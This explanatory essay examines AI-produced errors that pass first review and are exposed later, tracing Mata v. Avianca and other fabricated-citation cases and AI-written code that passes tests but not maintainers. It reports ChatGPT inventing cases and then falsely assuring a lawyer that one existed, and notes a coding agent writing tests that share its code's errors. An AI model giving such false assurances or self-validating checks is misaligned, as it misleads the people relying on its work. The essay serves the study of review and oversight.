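# AI errors that pass review and surface later, and whether they can still be debugged and patched

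## How an approved output can turn out to be wrong

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draft legal briefs, write software and do other work that people check before using. A lawyer may read the draft, or a programmer may run automatic tests on the code. Some wrong outputs pass the check, and people discover the mistake only later, for example when an opposing lawyer cannot find a cited case or when code that passed its tests fails for customers. Software engineers have long tolerated such mistakes because they can usually fix the ones that appear in use. How well this approach works for AI depends largely on how late people discover a mistake and whether they then have enough information to trace its cause.

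An *approved output* is AI-produced work that its first reviewer accepted, such as a signed legal brief or a code change merged into a project's shared code. The *first reviewer* is the person, test suite or tool whose acceptance puts the output into use. *Exposure* happens when someone else later learns that an approved output is wrong. The *exposure lag* is the time from approval, when the error is already present, to exposure.

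Engineers also distinguish a *fault*, the defect in a system, from a *failure*, an occasion when the defect causes a wrong result. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 attempt at a common vocabulary, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call a fault dormant until it begins to have an effect. For example, if a payroll program mishandles leap years, the fault is in the code through three years of correct payslips. The failure comes on 29 February, and exposure may come a week later, when an employee complains. The paper's definitions are meant to fit systems that include people and organisations as well as machines, which makes them useful in law, where what needs fixing is often an office routine.

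*Debug-and-patch* is the practice of improving a system by releasing it, observing its failures, finding their causes and repairing them, over and over. It has six steps:

1. **Release.** Someone approves the system or its output and puts it into use.
2. **Failure.** A fault produces a wrong result.
3. **Exposure.** Someone notices that the result is wrong.
4. **Diagnosis.** People trace the wrong result back to the fault.
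5. **Repair.** They remove the fault, or change the surrounding process so that it does less harm.
6. **Check that the repair worked.** They look for the old failure, and for any new one that the repair has caused.

People have to notice a failure before they can diagnose it, and without a diagnosis they can only guess at how to repair it.

### One full cycle: Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked the federal court for the Southern District of New York to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted precedents in which an airline's bankruptcy had suspended the two-year time limit. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always practised in state courts. His firm's subscription to Fastcase,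 a legal database, gave him limited access to federal cases, and the firm had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the two dominant services. He therefore used ChatGPT, which he believed was "like a super search engine".

This account and its dates come from Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* of 22 June 2023. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, and got a general answer that cited no cases. He then typed requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases", and the chatbot generated descriptions of decisions that no court had issued. Schwartz wrote the brief from those excerpts without the full text of any of the decisions. He could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March, which made LoDuca its first reviewer. LoDuca told the court that he had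 read it for "flow" and for large grammatical errors. He did not look up any of the cited cases, and trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than twenty-five years.

Avianca's lawyers replied on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support the points for which Mata's side cited them. They named seven missing decisions. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it and, by his own account, thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to access. The court then searched for the cases itself, could not find them all either, and on 11 and 12 April ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions.

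On 25 April LoDuca filed an affidavit, drafted by Schwartz, with copies or excerpts of eight of the nine cases. ChatGPT had invented six of them. These carried docket numbers and the names of sitting judges, and Castel found them "superficially consistent" with real opinions, but a careful reading revealed flaws. In *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a wrongful death claim turned into a complaint about an overbooked flight, and the text broke off without a conclusion. Another cited itself as precedent. On 4 May Castel's *Order to Show Cause* (2023) required LoDuca to explain why he should not be sanctioned, and set a hearing for 8 June. In an affidavit of 25 May, Schwartz became the first person on Mata's side to admit that the cases came from ChatGPT and were bogus.

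| Date in 2023 | Event | Days since filing | Step in the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | LoDuca signs and files the brief | 0 | Release and failure |
| 15 March | Avianca's lawyers write that they cannot find the cases | 14 | Exposure |
| 11–12 April | The court orders LoDuca to produce the decisions | 41–42 | Diagnosis begins |
| 25 April | LoDuca files the invented opinions | 55 | Diagnosis stalls |
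| 4 May | The court orders LoDuca to show cause | 64 | Diagnosis |
| 25 May | Schwartz admits that ChatGPT produced the cases | 85 | Diagnosis |
| 8 June | Both lawyers testify | 99 | Diagnosis |
| 22 June | The court imposes sanctions | 113 | Repair |

The lag to first exposure was fourteen days, and probably a little less, since Avianca's lawyers must have noticed the problem before they finished writing about it. The lag to the sanction was 113 days. The 99 days after exposure don't measure how hard the error was to diagnose, because Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* himself, failed to find it, and kept quiet. He may have done so even before the brief was filed (his testimony is ambiguous on the date). Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record "would look quite different" had they admitted the problem soon after the March reply or the April orders.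 Federal Rule 11, which makes lawyers answerable for what they file, also allows for quick correction by giving a lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct a paper when an opponent asks for sanctions under the rule.

Part of the trouble was that Schwartz used ChatGPT to check its own output. He asked it whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it replied that the case existed and was on both Westlaw and LexisNexis. Such a check adds almost nothing because it relies on the source of the error. The court relied on records independent of ChatGPT. The clerk of the appeals court named on *Varghese* confirmed that the decision was not authentic, and the published volume had a different case at that citation. Schwartz had kept his prompts and filed them with the court in June, so the judge could see the requests that led to the invented cases as well as the cases themselves.

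Castel imposed a penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm jointly, and made them write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. The firm widened its Fastcase subscription and arranged training on AI. These measures may well have fixed the office routine that had let the brief through. They did not change the brief itself, which no one on Mata's side ever asked to withdraw, or ChatGPT, since the order bound only the lawyers and their firm. Lawyers elsewhere could still make the same requests of ChatGPT, and many did something similar. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a running database of court decisions on AI-invented material, listed 1,455 decisions by 17 May 2026.

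The sixth step is the easiest to skip, but the aftermath of the ruling shows why it belongs in the cycle. The judge had attached the full text of *Varghese* to his opinion as a warning, under a watermark that forbade anyone to cite it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis both loaded that text into their databases at first, with live links on the citations inside it. A librarian who had been refreshing both sites on the night of the ruling wrote to contacts at the companies the next morning. Within a few days, both had replaced the text with a picture of the document and added disclaimers. The lawyers' own defence team also listed three of the fake cases in the table of authorities of its first brief on the sanctions, then caught and corrected the mistake. Both times, the attempt to deal with the error gave it a new way to spread, and someone noticed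 only by looking again. UNC Law Library reports that by June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a decision about the danger of invented cases.

### Which errors survive review

LoDuca's careless review was an extreme case of a common problem. Reviewers seldom observe correctness directly. They look for signs of it, such as a properly formatted citation or passing tests, and miss errors that don't affect those signs. In legal work, proper formatting used to be a fairly good sign, because a lawyer who typed out a volume and page number had usually looked the case up. But a chatbot can produce a properly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist.

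How easy an error is to spot depends on the check as much as on the error. The invented decisions in *Mata* were obvious to opponents with a legal database, although a man reading for grammar had missed them. Checking only that the cited cases existed would still have missed some errors in that litigation. Charlotin records ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven real cases whose content Mata's lawyers had misrepresented.

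A misrepresented source is harder to catch than an invented one because the source exists. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested commercial AI research tools for lawyers and called an answer "misgrounded" if it cited a real source that did not support the claim. In one example, LexisNexis's AI tool relied on the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The tool cited a different case that described *Casey*. That case was real and still good law, and LexisNexis's own citation checker marked it favourably, so a hurried reader would have seen nothing wrong. Magesh and colleagues explain that to catch such an error, a user has to open the source, read and understand it, judge its authority and compare it with the claim. For that reason, they consider these errors potentially more dangerous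 than outright invention.

The following made-up numbers illustrate how strong this selection can be. Suppose an AI system produces 100 outputs, of which 10 are wrong. Five of the wrong outputs have obvious errors and five have subtle ones. The reviewer catches the obvious errors 95% of the time and the subtle ones 20% of the time, and he approves all 90 correct outputs.

| | Conspicuous | Subtle | Total |
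|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs produced | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Caught by the reviewer, on average | 4.75 | 1 | 5.75 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |

The reviewer approves 94.25 outputs, of which 4.25, or 4.5%, are wrong. Review is therefore worth having, since the error rate was 10% without it. But 4 of the 4.25 remaining errors, or 94%, are subtle, compared with half of the errors before review. In general, review multiplies the odds that an error is subtle rather than conspicuous by the miss rate for subtle errors divided by the miss rate for conspicuous ones. Here that is 0.80 divided by 0.05, or 16, so the odds rise from one to one to sixteen to one.

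Even if nine of the ten errors were conspicuous and only one subtle, subtle errors would still make up 64% of those that pass review. The result depends on the gap between the miss rates. If a reviewer missed both kinds equally often, their proportions would stay the same.

Even if the reviewer caught every conspicuous error, the share of wrong work among approved outputs would fall only from 4.5% to 4.3%. Catching 40% of subtle errors instead of 20% would lower it to 3.5%. A second reviewer who looks at the same sign would mostly approve what the first approved.

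Improvements to an AI system can also give a reviewer false confidence. Suppose a new version makes half as many conspicuous errors but just as many subtle ones. The reviewer now catches about 3.4 errors per hundred outputs instead of 5.75, a drop of 41%, but the share of approved outputs that are wrong falls only from 4.5% to 4.3%. Judging by the errors he catches, he may reasonably feel that the system has become far more reliable.

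Software testers know a version of this as the pesticide paradox. Boris Beizer wrote in *Software Testing Techniques* (second edition, 1990) that every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs". *The Pesticide Paradox*, a page from testRigor, which sells testing tools, quotes this remark as the origin of the phrase. The phrase compares the remaining bugs to insects that survive a spray. The arithmetic above doesn't require the insects to adapt, though, because a fixed check applied once is enough to change the mix.

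Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, provide some evidence on whether, for AI checkers, the gap between the two kinds of error is as wide in practice as 95% against 20%. They planted errors in excerpts from real appellate briefs, added a set of AI-written case summaries, and asked language models with search tools to find the errors. Four of the five models in their main comparison found more than 80% of the citations to non-existent cases and more than 80% of those whose case name and reference did not match. None could reliably detect wrong page references. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best at finding errors, found 52.8% of them. The stronger models found more than 80% of the misrepresented content, and the weaker ones found about half.

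The gap is in the expected direction but narrower than in the made-up example, at least for a checker that opens and reads the source. The pattern also has exceptions, since GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations even though few human readers would notice a word or two replaced with synonyms. A program can easily compare a quotation with the original text once it has that text. GPT-5 did poorly on page references, largely because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Both results fit the idea that how subtle an error is depends on the check and on what the checker can access. The test used short excerpts with mostly artificial errors, and real briefs can run to well over a hundred pages, so these rates may overstate how well the tools would do in practice.

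The assumption that the reviewer approves every correct output did not hold in the same experiment. Only 40.8% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained a planted error. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, running in the company's Claude Code software, raised fewer false alarms (76.1% of its flags were right) but found only 62.8% of the errors, compared with 84.4% for GPT-5. A firm that wants to catch more of the subtle errors before release will probably have to spend more time checking correct work.

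Subtle errors are not necessarily more harmful than obvious ones. A misplaced synonym in a quotation may change nothing, while an invented precedent could decide a case. But errors that survive review tend to be harder to see, and later readers may rely on much the same signs as the first reviewer. Liu and colleagues came across more than ten citation typos that human authors had left in the original briefs, which were written before AI drafting tools came into use. The newest brief was over four years old. The typos may have harmed nobody, which is one likely reason they lasted.

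The error in *Mata* was relatively easy to find and trace afterward. Avianca's lawyers had good reason to look up the citations, public records could show whether a decision existed, Schwartz had saved his prompts, and a judge could compel answers. A misread precedent is harder for an opponent to spot, and a fault in merged code can go unnoticed until a rare input triggers it. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their designers intend, disagree about whether releasing AI and repairing it afterward can keep working for much more capable systems, whose first failure might be irreversible. Both that dispute and the everyday cases in courts and software raise the question of when late feedback still lets people find and remove the cause of an error.

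## How fabricated citations are discovered in court

A *fabricated citation* is a reference to a legal decision that does not exist, or a quotation that the cited decision does not contain. In *Mata*, the opposing lawyers exposed the invented cases within fourteen days. Other fabricated citations have gone undetected for longer, and two passed from a lawyer's filing into a signed court order. After the author signs a filing, the opposing side, the judge and the judge's staff, an appeal court, and anyone who reads the papers later may check it in turn. These groups differ in their resources for checking, their motives and when they look.

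### The opposing side

Opposing lawyers are usually the first to examine a filing. They must answer it by a deadline, so they tend to read it within days or weeks, and they can look up a citation in a legal database almost at once. Their client is also paying them to find weak points. In *Kaur v. Desso*, a 2025 case in the federal court for northern New York, government lawyers pointed out false quotations in a submission that the opposing lawyer had drafted with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. According to Charlotin's database, he did not correct them even after this was pointed out.

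Sometimes the two sides deal with fabricated citations before a judge has to look for them. A note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026), describes a New York bankruptcy case, *In re Prince Global Holdings*, in which opposing lawyers noticed invented cases in an emergency motion and told the party that had filed it. That party then reported the errors to the court and credited the lawyers who had caught them.

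Opposing lawyers can often win without reading the cases cited against them, so they may not notice fabricated citations. Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, sued the owners of two Los Angeles properties over unpaid wages and commissions. The judge ruled for the owners without a trial, and she appealed. In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), the California Court of Appeal found that her lawyer had used AI tools to draft his briefs and had not read the cases they cited. Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated, and his reply brief contained many more fabrications.

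The owners' lawyers answered these arguments on the merits and apparently didn't notice the fabricated citations. The court did, and according to WSHB's *First Published Opinion on AI-Fabricated Citations in Legal Briefs*, it issued an order before oral argument demanding an explanation. The court later refused to make Noland's lawyer pay the owners' legal fees because the owners "did not alert the court to the fabricated citations" and seem to have learned of them only from the court's order (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025).

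Two things probably helped the quotations go unnoticed. Most of the cases the brief quoted are real, so a lawyer who checked only that they existed would have found little wrong. For example, the brief attributed two sentences about repeated motions for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) to *Schimmel v. Levin*, a real case that never mentions summary judgment. The owners' lawyers also had little need to read *Schimmel*, because a 2005 California Supreme Court decision had already settled the point in their favour.

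Noland filed her notice of appeal on 25 July 2023, and the court published its opinion on 12 September 2025, so the false quotations in *Noland* went undetected for less than 26 months. That is a loose upper limit, because the brief came after the notice and the court's order came before the opinion.

Opposing lawyers have even less reason to check a citation when they agree with the point it supports. In *Dec v. Mullin*, a March 2026 decision by the federal appeal court for the Seventh Circuit, a lawyer cited two non-existent cases and included a false quotation in the "standard of review" section of his brief. That section says how closely an appeal court should examine the decision below, and nobody disputed the standard in this case. Greenberg Traurig report that the judges mainly faulted the lawyer who filed the brief, but that his opponents' failure to catch the errors also gave them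 "pause".

Opponents have more reason to check citations that could change the result than those that could not, so some of the false citations they miss may do little harm. But they can also miss important ones, as in *Noland*, where the false quotations supported Noland's main arguments, although those arguments were weak.

Opposing counsel can also miss invented citations because they are using AI the same way, and a lawyer who has not read the cases in his own brief is unlikely to read those in his opponent's. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in the federal court for northern Mississippi, both sides filed invented citations. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026), apparently about this case, reports that the judge removed lawyers after finding out that both sides had used AI to argue.

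Courts have begun to give lawyers more reason to check their opponents' citations. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a June 2025 brief did not exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the fake cases. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* reads the refusal of fees in *Noland* as a warning that lawyers who miss fabrications may lose the chance to recover their costs. A June 2026 ABA Journal article, which Currier (2026) reposted, found that more judges were criticising lawyers who failed to notice the mistakes as well as those who made them.

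In *Flycatcher*, the offending lawyer had answered the court's demand for an explanation by 18 July 2025, so the exposure lag was under seven weeks. According to Charlotin, the lawyer's answer also contained a false quotation, which he attributed to *Mata v. Avianca*.

### The judge and the judge's staff

Judges and their law clerks, the junior lawyers who research and draft for them, can search the same legal databases as the parties. A judge can also order a party to produce the decisions it cites, as the judge in *Mata* did. They have a reason to check, because a ruling that rests on a non-existent precedent may be overturned. They usually check when they prepare for a hearing or write a decision, which can be months after the filing.

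In *Suday v. Suday*, a Texas appeal from January 2026, the court looked for the cases cited in a supplemental brief by an appellant without a lawyer and found almost none of them. But a judge can often decide a case without determining whether its citations are real. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, decided in Kansas the same week, the court warned the plaintiff but did not establish whether his brief contained any invented material. Charlotin ran an automatic citation checker he had built on the brief and found at least two fabrications and several misrepresented sources.

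Judges may be least watchful when reading a draft of their own order. In many American courts, the winning side writes a proposed order and the judge signs it, with or without changes. A Georgia divorce case appears to show how invented cases can get into a ruling this way. Sufyan Esaam obtained a divorce from Nimat Shahid in 2022 after publishing notice of the lawsuit instead of having the papers delivered to her. She had moved to Texas, and in October 2023 she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. His lawyer's response cited two cases that do not exist. The trial judge denied Shahid's request in an order that relied on the same two cases. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia observed that the order "purports to have been prepared by" the husband's lawyer.

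Fabrications can also start in a judge's office. Charlotin's entry on *In re CorMedix*, a federal case in New Jersey, lists one invented case, five false quotations and two misrepresented cases in the judge's opinion, and names ChatGPT as the tool. The defendant pointed out the errors in a letter. In July 2025 the judge withdrew the opinion without giving a reason, and later issued a new one that did not mention the episode. During a congressional investigation, the judge blamed an intern.

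The same month, a federal judge in Mississippi issued a temporary order against state limits on teaching about diversity. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) lists the order's errors: a non-existent appeal decision, the wrong parties, made-up passages of legislation and sworn statements from fictitious people. The parties could spot some of these without a legal database because they knew who was in the lawsuit and who had given evidence.

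The judge replaced the order. When lawyers asked for an explanation, he called the errors clerical and wrote that "no further explanation is warranted". He too later gave the congressional investigators an explanation, saying that a law clerk was responsible. Charlotin's entry lists the tool as Perplexity. On 22 October 2026, about fifteen months after the order, the Fifth Circuit removed him from the case.

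In both cases, exposing the errors was easier than explaining them. The parties had a strong reason to read a ruling that bound them, and they could see that something was wrong with it. But they could not make the judge say how it had happened, whereas the judge in *Mata* could question the lawyers under oath.

### Appeal courts

An appeal court has legal databases, the lower court's record, and a litigant who wants to show that the earlier ruling was wrong. But it sees only the rulings that someone appeals, and it sees them late. In *Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam* (2024), Shahid pointed out the two invented cases when she applied for permission to appeal, which the Court of Appeals of Georgia granted on 18 July 2024. Her ex-husband's lawyer cannot have cited them before she asked to reopen the case in October 2023, so the exposure lag was under ten months. The appeal court cancelled the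 lower court's order on 30 June 2025, 347 days after it granted permission.

Esaam's lawyer did not mention the two cases in her brief to the appeal court. The brief cited 15 cases, and the court found that 11 of them either did not exist or were irrelevant to her point. She used one of the invented cases to support her request that Shahid's side pay her fees.

The appeal also shows why invented cases are easier to challenge than many other mistakes. Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the trial court hearing. Georgia's appeal courts normally presume that the trial judge followed the law when the transcript is missing. The Court of Appeals of Georgia held that Shahid had overcome this presumption because the order alone was enough to tell that the two cases it cited did not exist. If the order had misreported what a witness said, the missing transcript would probably have prevented any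 review.

The appeal exposed the error and removed its immediate effect, but the court could not find out how the error had occurred. It corrects mistakes of law and does not hear evidence, so it made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the invented cases into the order. It also could not decide whether Esaam had looked hard enough for his wife. It sent the case back to the trial court for a new hearing.

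### Later readers

Lawyers looking for arguments to reuse, librarians, journalists and academics may still read the papers after the parties have finished. Many of them have the databases needed to check citations, but they have no deadline and usually nothing to gain from checking. Charlotin is an exception, because he collects cases of fabricated citations and has developed a product that detects them. He made his discovery in *Mendez* after the court had finished with the brief.

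A later reader can also pass the mistake on. The lawyer in *Dec v. Mullin* at first denied having used AI, then told the court that he had copied the invented cases from another brief, one that Greenberg Traurig describe as "unlocatable". If his account is right, the fabrications were already in that brief, and he assumed they had been checked because they appeared there. Nobody can say when that brief was written or whether anyone objected to it, so it is unknown how long its errors went undetected.

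### What Charlotin's database counts

Most figures on AI-invented citations come from Charlotin's running list. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation alone does not qualify a case, though Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use remained unconfirmed. For each decision he records the court, the date, the type of party, the AI tool if known, the kinds of error and the outcome.

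These rules leave out any error that never led to a ruling. If a lawyer withdraws a brief as soon as the opponent complains, there may be no decision to list. The database therefore probably under-represents the errors that were corrected quickest, and it misses those that nobody noticed. An entry doesn't always mean that someone was punished, since many record only a warning.

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on 12 October 2026. The list then had 2,184 cases, including 1,492 from the United States. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gives a total of 2,203, including 1,264 from 2026.

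Pro se litigants, who conduct a case without a lawyer, are the authors in 885 of the American entries, and lawyers are in 587, or 39%. One entry involves both groups and about twenty involve neither, including some that concern judges, prosecutors or expert witnesses. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford quoted in Willison (2025), connects the large share of pro se litigants to the cost of lawyers, which leaves people dependent on free or cheap AI tools.

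| Year of decision | All US entries | US entries involving a lawyer | Canadian decisions with fictitious citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 4 | – |
| 2024 | – | 14 | 7 |
| 2025 | 526 | 207 | 80 |
| 2026 | 574 (to end of June) | 361 (to 12 October) | 51 (to 13 April) |

The first column of figures comes from Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) and the second from Vaquill, both based on Charlotin's list. The Canadian figures come from National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026), which instead counts fictitious citations whatever their origin. It found 249 in 138 decisions by 45 courts and tribunals. The courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in 102 of those decisions (74%). Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had listed 100 suspected and confirmed UK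 cases by late October 2026.

Late additions to Charlotin's list make its newest figures hard to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the worldwide total at an estimated 712 on 29 December 2025. Demir's numbers imply that by October 2026 the list held 939 decisions from before 2026, almost a third more. Most of the difference must be older decisions that reached Charlotin late. Keckley's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (2026) reports research finding that cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. If that research relies on a similar running list, late additions could shrink or even erase the decline.

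### Twelve cases sorted by who found the error

The database has no column for who noticed an error or for the date of the filing that contained it, so it cannot be used to calculate how long errors took to be exposed. The table below is a hand-coded sample of twelve cases in which a court opinion, a database entry or a lawyer's account indicates who found the problem.

| Case | Where the error was | Who exposed it | Exposure lag |
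|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (US, 2023) | Brief | Opponent | 14 days |
| *Kaur v. Desso* (US, 2025) | Legal submission | Opponent | Unknown |
| *Zlatin v. Assayag* (Israel, 2025) | Court submission | Opponent, it seems | Unknown |
| *In re Prince Global Holdings* (US, 2026) | Emergency motion | Opponent | Unknown |
| *In re CorMedix* (US, 2025) | Judge's opinion | Defendant | Unknown |
| *Shahid v. Esaam* (US, 2025) | Response, then court order | Opponent, on appeal | Under 10 months |
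| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (US, 2025) | Brief | Lawyer who reported it | Under 7 weeks |
| *Massetti v. Greenspring* (US, 2026) | Complaint | Court and opponent (order unclear) | Unknown |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free* (US, 2025) | Appeal briefs | Court | Under 26 months |
| *Suday v. Suday* (US, 2026) | Appeal brief | Court | Unknown |
| *Dec v. Mullin* (US, 2026) | Appeal brief | Court | Unknown |
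| *Mendez v. City of Topeka* (US, 2026) | Brief | Charlotin's checker | Unknown |

A party to the case found the fabricated citations in six of the twelve cases, and the court alone found them in three. These proportions can't be reliably generalized to court filings, because *Noland* and *Dec* are well known for errors that the opponents missed, and most entries in the database do not record who found the errors. The sample does confirm that later checks catch some errors that earlier ones miss.

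Only four cases give any information about the lag between filing and discovery, and three of those figures are upper limits. The two shortest figures come from trial courts and the two longest from appeals. This is consistent with later checks taking longer, but four cases are far too few to establish it. A researcher could get much better figures from the docket, the court's dated list of everything filed in a case, which normally shows when a brief was filed and when someone first complained about it.

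### Where the advantages of a courtroom end

The error in *Mata* was easy to expose because the opponent had a reason to look, there were public records to check against, and the judge could demand answers. Most litigation shares these features, but few other settings combine all three. Even so, checking takes a long time when there are sixty citations to look up instead of one. In *Zlatin*, an Israeli court agreed with the defendants' lawyer that non-existent citations are especially burdensome because they force the other side to check every reference.

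Discovery often depends on the opponent having a lawyer. Someone without one may have no access to a full legal database and may not think to doubt a confident citation, so the judge becomes the first person equipped to check it. In *AQ v. BW*, a 2025 dispute before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal over the sharing of an intimate image, neither side had a lawyer. One of them relied on an invented version of a section of the tribunal's own governing statute. The tribunal recognised that AI had probably invented the text, but it might have missed a fabricated citation to an obscure precedent, which would have been less familiar than its own statute.

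This may also distort the split between pro se litigants and lawyers in Charlotin's list. A person without a lawyer who sues a company or a public body faces professionals who can check his citations, while a lawyer who files invented cases against such a person faces less scrutiny. Pro se litigants may therefore make up 59% of the American entries partly because others catch their errors more often. The database cannot show how large this effect is because it contains only the errors that somebody caught.

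An opponent also loses this advantage when the fabricated citations are in a proposed order. The order reaches the judge as finished text that may look like routine paperwork, and once the judge signs it, the losing side has to challenge a court ruling instead of a rival's brief. At least one Georgia judge now requires certified citations in proposed orders as well as briefs, under the Fulton County Superior Court's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2026).

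The quick lookup does not catch a real case cited for a point it does not support. Demir counts 933 matters in Charlotin's list, or 42%, that involve this kind of error. An AI model can easily make it when it cannot find a precedent that fits. In an experiment, Demir removed the correct court holding from the answer choices, and six general-purpose language models still chose a wrong one in 38% to 86% of the questions.

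Opponents and judges seem to find misrepresented cases mostly in filings that also contain more obvious errors. In a hand count of 94 entries in Charlotin's list, covering 4 to 24 July 2025 and 13 to 26 January 2026, 40 record a misrepresented source, and at least 38 of those also record an invented authority or a false quotation. One explanation is that careless users of AI tend to make several kinds of mistake at once. Another is that readers who find an invented case become suspicious and check the other citations, but have no such reason to check when a brief misrepresents only real cases.

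Both explanations are probably partly true, but the list doesn't show how much each contributes. A lone misreading is also less likely to enter the database, because lawyers overstated precedents long before they had AI. A judge who finds that a case doesn't support the claim can reject the argument without asking how it was written.

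## How defects in merged AI-written code come to light

Unlike a lawyer who files a brief, a programmer who merges a faulty change seldom faces an opponent who has a deadline and is paid to find the fault. But people can find faults in software by running it. Developers try the code on examples before they accept it, and every later use of the program tests it again. Some faults that get past the first reviewer stop a service within minutes. Others give slightly wrong results for months, and often the only trace of their discovery is a later change to the faulty lines.

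### What tests and code review leave open

A test suite is a set of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. When every test passes, developers know that the code gave the expected results for those inputs on the machine that ran the tests. They have to infer how it behaves in other cases, because they can't test them all. For example, a function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible input pairs, and a computer that checked a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to get through them.

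Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent, an AI system that can edit files and run commands by itself, to write code for discount vouchers. The tests cover a valid voucher, an expired one and a misspelt one, and the tests all pass. The code may still fail when a customer uses two vouchers on one order, because no test covers that. It may work for one customer at a time but fail when ten thousand check out in the same minute. The real payment service may round prices differently from the stand-in used in the tests. A thief may find that an order for minus one items produces a refund. Developers can test for each of these problems, but only if someone thinks of it beforehand.

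If the agent also writes the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding of the task into both the code and the tests, so the tests will pass even though the code is wrong. The lawyer Steven Schwartz similarly relied on ChatGPT to check its own output when he asked it whether *Varghese*, a case it had made up, was real.

In a code review, another developer reads the proposed change, usually as a list of added and removed lines. Good reviewers can catch defects that no test covers, such as a missing permission check or well-written code that solves the wrong problem. But they mostly see the lines that changed, and have to work out in their heads how those lines will behave with the rest of the system under real traffic.

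### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark for coding agents, evaluates patches only with tests. Its 500 tasks come from real issues in open-source projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, then writes a patch. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, the benchmark then runs tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, as well as tests that passed before and should still pass.

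METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, checked whether the people who run such projects would accept patches that pass the tests. Four active maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches, nearly all of which had passed, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. METR estimates that the maintainers would have refused to merge roughly half of the passing patches.

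That estimate includes an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged and accepted only 68% of them, so whether a change gets in depends partly on who reviews it and when. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a 34% acceptance rate into a score of 50%. Without the adjustment, the share of AI patches that maintainers would merge was only a third to a half of the share that passed the tests.

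Many of the rejections had nothing to do with errors. Maintainers could reject a patch because it broke other code or failed to solve the problem, but also because it was verbose or ignored the project's style. Only the first two faults would be likely to cause a failure after merging. Both occurred among patches that had passed the tests, but the share of rejections doesn't measure how many patches were wrong. With Anthropic's newer models, code quality alone accounted for a growing share of the problems.

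The agents also had only one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. METR does not claim the models were incapable of passing review, and the newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later ones may do better. A harder benchmark from June 2026 suggests maintainers' standards are still difficult to meet. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built the benchmark with more than 20 maintainers. Hyrax (2026) reports that the best model on the benchmark's hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4%.

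Tests can also reject good code, which wastes work but puts no faulty code into use. OpenAI points out that tests written to check one particular change can be too strict and fail other correct solutions. When METR's maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues, they found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of those issues.

### From merge to exposure

Once code is in use, engineers usually watch it with monitoring software, which alerts them when error messages multiply or sales drop. Monitoring quickly catches failures that stop something from working, but it is poor at catching wrong results that look normal. For example, a shop that charges too little tax still completes its sales. Users may report such a mistake if they know the correct result. Developers find other faults when they return to the same code for another reason.

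Security holes are different because the code may do everything its users want, so a researcher or an attacker has to look for them. If someone publishes a hole in a shared component, every project that uses the component can scan for it, even if nothing has gone wrong there yet.

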